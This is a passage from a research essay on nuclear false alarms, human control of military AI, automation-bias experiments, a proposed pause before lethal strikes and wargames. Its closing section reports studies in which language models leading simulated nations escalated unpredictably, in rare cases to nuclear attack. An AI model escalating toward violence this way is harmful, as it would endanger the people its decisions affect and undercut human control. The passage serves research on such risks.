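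Other accounts conflict with Brown's. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had increased their alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists states that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to a summary published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown had full access to the reports but also an interest in defending the system, and the public record does not settle whether the official figure of six minutes is correct.

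At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later a display at the Pentagon showed a different attack. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the displays at the command posts showed different attacks.

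The Pentagon's duty officer then opened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But opening the conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD log (Budura, 1980), shows that about half an hour passed between the first threatening display and the end of the conference.

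NORAD traced the fault to a chip that cost 46 cents. To check its lines, NORAD continuously transmitted a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own screens looked normal. On 6 June, the fault recurred while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the error. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the duty officers needed only a missile display conference, which lasted about two minutes.

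*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a fifth threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater's total of four is more likely correct, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, written that day, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

In the best-known story about the period, one of these alarms led Odom to wake Brzezinski at three in the morning and report 250 Soviet missiles. He then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

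In these incidents, written rules called for quick action that could be reversed, such as starting engines, and reserved irreversible action for senior people with better evidence. After June 1980, officers tightened the rule for starting engines. The Strategic Air Command had alerted its bombers at any indication of attack. Under the new rule, Budura notes, it would normally wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in its system or until direct data arrived from the sensors.

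Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test. Attacks are also more likely in a crisis, which makes the same false display more convincing.

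The senators also asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that came after stray data. They thought officers need checklists under that kind of pressure, but that it might be impossible to write one for every scenario.

### Officers who departed from the procedure

In at least one American alarm, the duty officer used his judgment instead of following the written procedure. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have called a conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. He considered doing so but decided against it, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was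 passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Until then, NORAD's stated confidence had been a good guide. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had assessed the confidence as "no" every time. In October the radar was working and detected a real object, but the software misidentified it.

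The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is a clearer case of discretion. No official record is public, so accounts depend on interviews with the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and on his commander's recollections. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very poor.

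Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid. He told the BBC in 2013 that his operators could see no missiles, but that the protocol required him to rely on the computer. Within about five minutes he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it had only recently entered service. He was not certain, and ground radars could not confirm his judgement until some minutes later, when any missiles would have risen above the horizon. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

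Petrov declined to endorse a false attack warning to senior officers, who would have had only minutes to question it. It is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war, because he did not control any missiles and the officers might also have doubted the warning.

His reasoning also had a weakness. He believed an attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, which was itself a kind of rule, and an enemy who knew of it could have started with five. The October duty officer relied on better evidence. If the missile had been real, a second radar should have detected it and it should have landed.

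### A retaliation that Kennedy postponed

On 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers discussed how to respond if someone shot down a U-2 spy plane photographing Soviet missiles in Cuba. The minutes record an expectation that, if the attack was clearly hostile, advisers would recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft site most likely to be responsible. Kennedy delegated the decision to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara if the president was unavailable and the evidence was very clear.

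The plan was less automatic than popular accounts suggest. Kennedy's advisers had agreed on a default response, but he had kept the decision for himself when he could be reached, and pre-authorisation was limited.

On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The news reached the advisers during their afternoon meeting, which Kennedy was secretly recording. In the published transcripts, Kennedy treats the attack as an escalation and several advisers favour destroying the site. McNamara says it is too late in the day when someone asks whether the Air Force could do it that evening. That night, Kennedy decided to continue surveillance the next day. The United States would attack all the anti-aircraft sites if the Cubans or Soviets fired again and Moscow had not given a satisfactory answer.

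Kennedy's discretion and the approach of darkness both contributed to the delay. He kept the threat of force but now required a second attack, rather than just one, before carrying it out. The crisis had eased by the following morning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

Historians later learned that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval. The attack met the conditions of the advisers' rule, since it was hostile and came from a Soviet-operated site, but following the rule would have meant misjudging Khrushchev's intentions. An automated system with the same trigger would have struck within minutes and killed Soviet troops during the last hours of negotiation. Nobody can show that this would have led to war, but the delay gave Khrushchev time to respond, and a faster strike would not have saved Anderson.

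### Could machines start a war between themselves?

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, described the danger of a "flash war", in which two sides' machines would keep reacting to each other before people could intervene. He compared it to the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. The argument is plausible only if several conditions hold together.

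First, both sides must let machines start harmful actions without approval for each case. Navies already let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, but destroying a missile does no damage to the country that fired it. No state is known to let a machine alone decide on a nuclear launch. Even in November 1979, when an automatic display set off the American response, people sent up the fighters.

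For a loop to form, one side's reaction must also set off the other's. American reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", though the White House aide Odom dismissed the protest as propaganda in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. Brezhnev wrote after newspapers had reported the incident, and historians don't know whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert when it happened. If it had not, the American alert could not have set off a Soviet one at the time.

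Military systems are also less tightly linked than markets. Trading programs use the same exchanges, receive the same prices within a fraction of a second and can act without moving anything physical. Opposing armed forces hide their sensors and triggers from each other, their missiles take minutes to arrive and their launchers run out of ammunition. Short-range drone combat and automated attack and defense of computer networks are more like markets. Better surveillance would link other military systems more tightly, especially if both sides used software to watch each other's bombers and adjust their own alert levels.

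Each reaction must then be at least as severe as the one before, which depends on what the rules allow. If a ship's system may shoot only at an approaching missile, the exchange ends when the missiles stop. If it may also attack the launcher, as in the October 1962 plan, each defensive strike is also a new attack for the other side to answer.

The last condition is that nobody can stop the fighting in time. People took minutes to identify the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false. That was fast enough for missiles with a 30-minute flight, but it would be far too slow for two drone swarms a few kilometres apart. In a market, the exchange can halt trading for everyone. A flash war would be harder to start than a flash crash, but it would also be harder to stop, because two enemies have no such authority above them.

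No flash war is known to have occurred, and these conditions are least likely to hold for intercontinental nuclear weapons. The more credible danger is a rapid exchange between conventional forces that leaves leaders facing losses, and perhaps a nuclear threat, before they understand how it started. People would still make the nuclear decision, but in a crisis created by machines.

### Time gained and time spent

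Automation can also slow a crisis down. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that automated systems, if governments use them properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide. If software had identified the November 1979 error in one minute instead of six, a president facing missiles with a 30-minute flight time would have had five more minutes. But they expected governments that feared losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

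Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that speakers at a forum on nuclear disarmament made the opposite prediction, that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options. The two predictions are compatible because governments can leave the time saved by faster analysis to the decision-maker or use it up by planning to respond sooner. A written rule could protect the decision-maker's extra time, for example by forbidding a launch recommendation until a set number of minutes had passed, unless a second type of sensor had confirmed the attack.

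Software for detecting nuclear missile attacks cannot be trained on real ones, because there have been none, so developers would have to use simulations. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulation designed to look real, and a program trained on similar material might have classified it as a real attack with great confidence. Officers found the error by comparing the display with readings from satellites and radars that were not receiving the test data. Automating that comparison would probably help more than a program that judged only the display.

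### A record written by survivors

None of the known alarms led to a nuclear launch. Brzezinski's seven false alarms and the five incidents that GAO lists for 1979 and 1980 total 12. If each carried the same independent risk of launch, zero launches in 12 alarms would still be compatible with a risk of up to 22% per alarm, at the 95% confidence level.

A selection effect further weakens the record as evidence. If one of the alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to count it. Surviving historians will therefore find no such war in the record, whether the risk was small or large. A limited nuclear exchange would have left historians and archives, so its absence is more informative.

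Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980, a smaller version of the one on 3 June, until the National Security Archive released documents in 2012. Most Soviet records remain closed, so researchers cannot compare how often the two countries' procedures failed.

The record is also biased in favour of restraint. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so everyone who doubted one was right, and an instruction to ignore all warnings would have been right every time. The cases show how people found particular errors, and they support using independent sensors rather than repeated copies of the same data. But they are not evidence of how many real attacks the same people would have missed, or of whether Petrov's judgement would be a better policy than a well-designed rule.

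### What governments have promised

By May 2024 the United States, Britain and France had committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and an American official called on China and Russia to do the same, according to Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control*. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China had not made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

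Two years later, Xi and President Trump reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions nuclear launch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments haven't explained how they would monitor compliance. They also still have to decide which operations count as major.

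Trump, Xi and President Putin also signed a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A month earlier, India, which has nuclear weapons, had told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

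Most of these statements concern the final decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, among the nine opponents. Three of the six had already promised human control of nuclear weapons. Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports one objection, that the wording was vague and could restrict military development.

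The wider scope matters because a person can make the final decision and still depend entirely on a machine for information about what is happening. After the radar alarm of October 1979, Odom wrote that the White House could have put Carter on the line instantly, but that he would have had only uncertain data and no basis for a confident decision. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons included early-warning systems in their own appeal for human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

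## Experiments on people judging under time pressure

A person who makes the final decision may still accept whatever a machine recommends. Records of real alarms can't show how often this happens, because nobody can replay the same alarm with different advice. Experimenters can give many people the same task, change the advice, the time allowed or the instructions, and count the errors. These studies are less realistic, since nobody in them was in danger and many participants did not do the job for a living.

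### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape showed which side an aircraft belonged to. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The last five were harder, and some images hid one of the three features completely.

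In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A note described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

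The cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of recommendations and the public after 11.6%. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, without explaining the difference. On either count, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. The lower set of figures breaks down as follows:

| Source of the advice | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
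| Described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Only the cadets' response to the description of testing was statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as well-calibrated trust, because a tested system normally deserves more confidence than an untested one. But in the experiment, advice from a "tested" source was no more likely to be right, and the cadets could not check the label. Officers who rely on a certificate for a targeting system cannot check it either, so their trust is justified only to the extent that the testing was sound.

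To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

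The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence of how often people reject good advice, although they conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. They report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 rounds, but the AI's advice would have been right in only about 258 of them. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those 258 rounds, although they had got 77% right in practice. In most of the 229 rounds, they had probably agreed with the advice from the start and had nothing to change.

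It is also hard to tell why the cadets did better than the public. The public scored 52% on the five practice questions, where guessing would have scored 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the gap may come from skill or effort rather than a different attitude to machines. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five questions are a crude measure of skill.

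The groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI chatbots were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because recognising the aircraft requires no technical knowledge. But using AI every day could change how people respond to its advice, even if it doesn't help them recognise aircraft. The cadets also attended a single American academy and 72% were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43% were men. The cadets' training may explain the result, as the researchers suggest, but they acknowledge that they have not proved it.

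Real operators may do worse than the cadets for another reason. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a military would use only a system that was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice. It could not show how often people fail to act because a machine has given no warning, as when air defence operators miss an attack that the software also missed.

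Written rules could make either error more likely. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard operating procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who followed such a procedure would make the same mistakes as a biased operator, but the people who wrote the procedure would be at fault. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

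### Threats that a machine would carry out

By Schelling's reasoning, the people threatened should find a threat more believable if a machine will carry it out than if a leader might relent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents did not have to answer within seconds, so the results concern how people judge a fast automated reaction, not how well they judge under time pressure.

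The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

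The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public, about half of whom read each version. The version with the automated threat stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might have an override. They removed it and the matching sentence about Putin for a second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024. They used the new wording again in October 2024 with 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

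The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the explicit threat under Putin's control:

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Willingness to yield | Greater | No significant difference | Greater |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

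Schwartz and Horowitz measured willingness to yield by asking respondents whether they would support using missiles or strike aircraft despite the threat. In the first experiment, 20% strongly opposed using them after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the threat under Putin's control. Among MPs, support was about 9 percentage points lower after the automated threat. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points.

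The MPs' answers are puzzling because they became more willing to yield even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. With 117 respondents, the result could also be due to chance. The statistical tests also appear to be one-sided, meaning they count only a difference in the predicted direction as evidence of an effect. A two-sided test would roughly double the reported p-value of 0.04 for the seven-point scale, taking it above the usual 0.05 threshold.

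Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after an ambiguous warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats were also more credible and effective among MPs, although the effects were smaller. A government could therefore gain much of the advantage of automation by stating its threat clearly, while keeping control of its weapons.

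That advantage has drawbacks. After explicit threats, the public saw Russia as more dangerous, was more willing to increase military spending and was less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to these reactions in the first experiment, perhaps because they were already strong.

Real governments would also find it harder to make an automated threat believable. The scenario told respondents that the system was on, but a real opponent might suspect a bluff or a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat. The experiments offer moderate evidence that automation can impress the public, and weaker evidence that it would change a politician's decision. They do not measure how often such a system would launch by mistake.

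### A five-second pause

If people accept bad advice because they have too little time, a rule could give them more. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026) that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles or ships. It would exempt defences against incoming rockets, shells and missiles. Some of these defences must react within milliseconds.

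Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a written rule that would protect discretion by slowing the machine down with a pause of at least five seconds. Rules of engagement could require a longer pause where there were many civilians or the target was ambiguous. Commanders could waive the pause when a mission required it, but the group wants them to notify Congress when they do.

Viteznik bases the five-second figure on two kinds of experiment. Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars supposedly show that people understand almost nothing in less than three seconds and gain little more after seven. A study of soldiers identifying targets supposedly shows that a ten-second delay does harm. Five seconds is midway between three and seven and well below ten, but neither kind of experiment supports the figure that directly.

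In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road with four or six other cars, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was moving faster than their own car, slower, or at the same speed.

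People learned different things at different speeds. They placed cars in the correct lane about as well after 3-second clips as after longer ones. Their count of the cars stopped improving significantly after 7 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' positions after 12. Their judgements of relative speed kept improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people first have to find the cars before they can watch how they move.

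The experiment had no five-second clip, and participants did not have to decide anything. Participants also knew they would have to reproduce the scene and weren't reading or playing a game beforehand, so the researchers warn that real drivers might need longer. They conclude that no single warning time suits all situations, because the time needed depends on how complicated the traffic is.

Other driving experiments come closer to testing five seconds, with mixed results. Lu and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Mok and others in which few drivers got through a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. This is the best evidence for Viteznik's number. But in a 2016 study by Samuel and others, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as people who had been driving all along. In another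 simulator experiment, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29% of hidden hazards with four seconds' warning and 47% with six. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness.

An average response time also doesn't show how slow some people are. Eriksson and Stanton observed 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, according to University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Claims Journal (2017) reported that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Some may have been in no hurry, so these may not be the shortest times they could manage. Still, the researchers advised designers to allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

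Weapons operators differ from drivers in ways that could make five seconds too long or too short. An operator may already be watching the screen, and the display can give a target's speed as a number, which drivers have to work out from a moving picture. But while a driver only has to avoid a collision, an operator may need to check whether a radio signal really came from the ship in the photograph, and that alone could easily take more than five seconds.

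The ten-second limit rests on a misreading of *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). In the experiments, done for Canada's defence research agency, volunteers played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game. They had to shoot enemies and spare friends, and could tell them apart by weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether the rifle was aimed.

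In the first experiment, 24 volunteers did this without help, with a rifle-mounted device that identified friends, and with a hand-held map of friendly positions. Both devices raised the share of enemies they shot and lowered the share of friends they shot. In the second experiment, another 24 volunteers used the map. In some rounds, it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. In those rounds, the volunteers shot about as many enemies as before but significantly more friends, even when the researchers had warned them about the lag.

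The ten seconds were therefore the age of the information, not how long people had to think. The result does not show that a ten-second pause before firing would be harmful, or that a five-second pause would be safe. It does reveal a danger if the screen freezes while the operator reviews a recommendation. After five seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second would be 1.25 kilometres from its displayed position. The display would have to keep updating during the pause, and the machine would have to withdraw its recommendation if the new data contradicted it.

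A minimum delay also doesn't guarantee attention. If a machine recommends ten targets at once, a single five-second wait leaves half a second for each. An operator who trusts the machine can spend the pause just waiting for the button to work. Kahn and colleagues gave their participants 7 or 10 seconds to study each aircraft, more than Viteznik's minimum, and some still switched to wrong answers. Viteznik accepts that operators also need training and a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation.

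The delay would matter most for decisions that are urgent but not exempt. The captains in the Red Sea had 9 to 15 seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, so a five-second wait would have used a third to just over half of that time. Defence against such a missile would be exempt, but defence against a fast attack boat might depend on a waiver. Viteznik also concedes that an enemy without a similar rule could gain an advantage.

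The driving studies support the claim that one or two seconds is too short for a person to take in an unfamiliar scene. They don't show that five seconds is enough to judge a target, or that it is better than four or eight. A military could get better evidence by inserting wrong recommendations into exercises and measuring how long operators need to catch them. It could then set a different minimum time for each system and type of target, based on the slower operators as well as the average.

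### Checklists in a medical crisis

Medicine offers more direct evidence that written instructions can help people under pressure. An operating team usually has minutes instead of seconds, but its crises are also rare and stressful, and a missed step can kill. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance*, give a rate of 1.4 anaesthesia-related cardiac arrests per 10,000 children having operations other than heart surgery. At that rate, an anaesthetist who treats 500 such children a year would see one about every 14 years, too seldom to learn the response from experience.

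In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues published a trial in which 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps without a checklist and 6% with one.

Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one set in a surgical ward, where staff omitted 33% of critical steps without a written aid and 10% with one. In a simulated intensive care unit, a checklist raised the number of key tasks completed from seven to nine.

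These trials measured whether teams took the steps that guidelines recommend, and the checklists prescribe the same steps. The measure is reasonable if those steps save lives, but it favours the checklist. It would miss cases in which a good doctor rightly departed from the list, and it doesn't fully capture the harm from choosing the wrong list, the medical equivalent of responding to a false alarm. At most, the trials show that written instructions reduce omissions once a team knows, at least roughly, what kind of crisis it faces.

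The benefit of checklists is less certain outside a simulation centre. A randomised trial published in 2021, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, simulated emergencies in the clinics where primary-care staff worked and found no significant effect from checklists. The earlier trials had used volunteers, who may have been more willing or better prepared to follow checklists.

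The clinic staff had problems that no list of steps could solve. Many teams struggled to ventilate a patient with a bag and mask, and staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of cases. An instruction to give adrenaline helps little if staff don't know how to use the injector. Military rules have the same limit, since an order to confirm a target with a second sensor saves no time if the operator cannot find the right display.

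People must also remember to use the checklist. Siddiqui and colleagues note that clinicians often fail to use written aids consistently even when they are available. In their trial, they therefore randomly assigned whether each trainee had a checklist and whether each received an introduction to it. An armed force that writes a rule for a rare crisis would similarly need to rehearse it.

### Varying speed and rules together

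None of these experiments varied both the time available and the clarity of the rules. Lu and colleagues varied the time but asked for no decision. Kahn and colleagues set time limits and varied the advice, but gave everyone the same instructions for identifying aircraft. Bryant and Smith also gave all their volunteers the same rules. The medical trials compared people with and without written instructions, and *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* compared a checklist in a headset with one on paper and with none. But they do not show whether a checklist would still help if the team had a tenth of the time.

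A suitable experiment could give some participants 5 seconds for the aircraft task and others 30. Half of each group would get a vague instruction to fire only if they judged the aircraft hostile. The other half would get a precise instruction to fire only if at least two of the three features matched an enemy aircraft. If clear rules make fast responses possible, the precise instruction should reduce errors most in the 5-second group. If people need time to recall and apply a rule, the precise instruction might help that group least.

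The researchers would need to count both false alarms and misses, because instructions can easily shift the balance between them. Volunteers in Bryant and Smith's pilot studies were so afraid of shooting friends that they held back too often, so Bryant and Smith rewrote the instructions to stress the urgency of stopping every enemy.

Some rounds should also include cases that the precise rule gets wrong, such as a friendly aircraft whose damaged tail and wing tip resemble an enemy's. Without these cases, participants could do well just by obeying the rule, and the experiment could not measure what people lose when they have no time to notice that a rule doesn't fit.

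## Simulated crises with human players and language models

The volunteers in those experiments judged one aircraft or one threat at a time, and no opponent responded to what they did. In a crisis, each side's response changes what the other faces next. Wargames, simulated conflicts in which players make decisions and deal with the consequences, can reproduce this exchange. Armed forces use them to train officers and to explore situations that have rarely or never occurred.

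In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that much of a game's value comes from seeing how the players reasoned, such as which intelligence they dismissed or whether working in a team made them more aggressive. A game can show how people might get into a war that nobody wanted, but not how likely that is, because the designers chose the situation and the players know that nobody will die.

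Researchers have also begun using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play the leaders. A team can run hundreds of these games in hours, but the results are evidence about the models, not people.

### Human players and imaginary machines

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a game about a future confrontation in East Asia. The human players could set their forces to different levels of autonomy, and they used these settings partly to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, as the flash-war argument predicts. The game shows that experienced people found this sequence plausible, but it was a single game without real autonomous weapons, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such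 escalation would happen.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports an apparently contrary finding. In early 2023, CSIS ran two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. All advised Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with the nuclear-armed Purple State. Unknown to the players, Purple State followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a diplomatic crisis to conventional strikes on Green State's early-warning radars and air bases. The players were randomly divided into two groups, one that knew how much AI Purple State used in its military and government and one that knew only that it used some.

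The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military measures in the first round. They also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The main difference came in the third round, when players who did not know how Purple State used AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. Some argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the games are weak evidence for this. With about 14 people in each group, a standard statistical test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. The games also varied what players knew about the enemy's AI, not how fast machines could act. Purple State's moves came from a script, and no machine on either side could fire before a person decided. The CSIS result therefore doesn't contradict RAND's, which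 depended on machines reacting by themselves.

The players' discussions are more informative than the statistics. Players who knew about Purple State's AI considered attacking the systems that supported its decisions, partly to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data. CSIS warns that blinding an opponent could set off automatic retaliation of the kind associated with Perimeter.

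### The first games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some games started in peacetime, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

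All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive.

These games had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often agreed with the experts on the general approach, but they could be more aggressive in particular decisions, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. The game offered no nuclear options, so it does not show whether experts would have been more restrained than models about using nuclear weapons.

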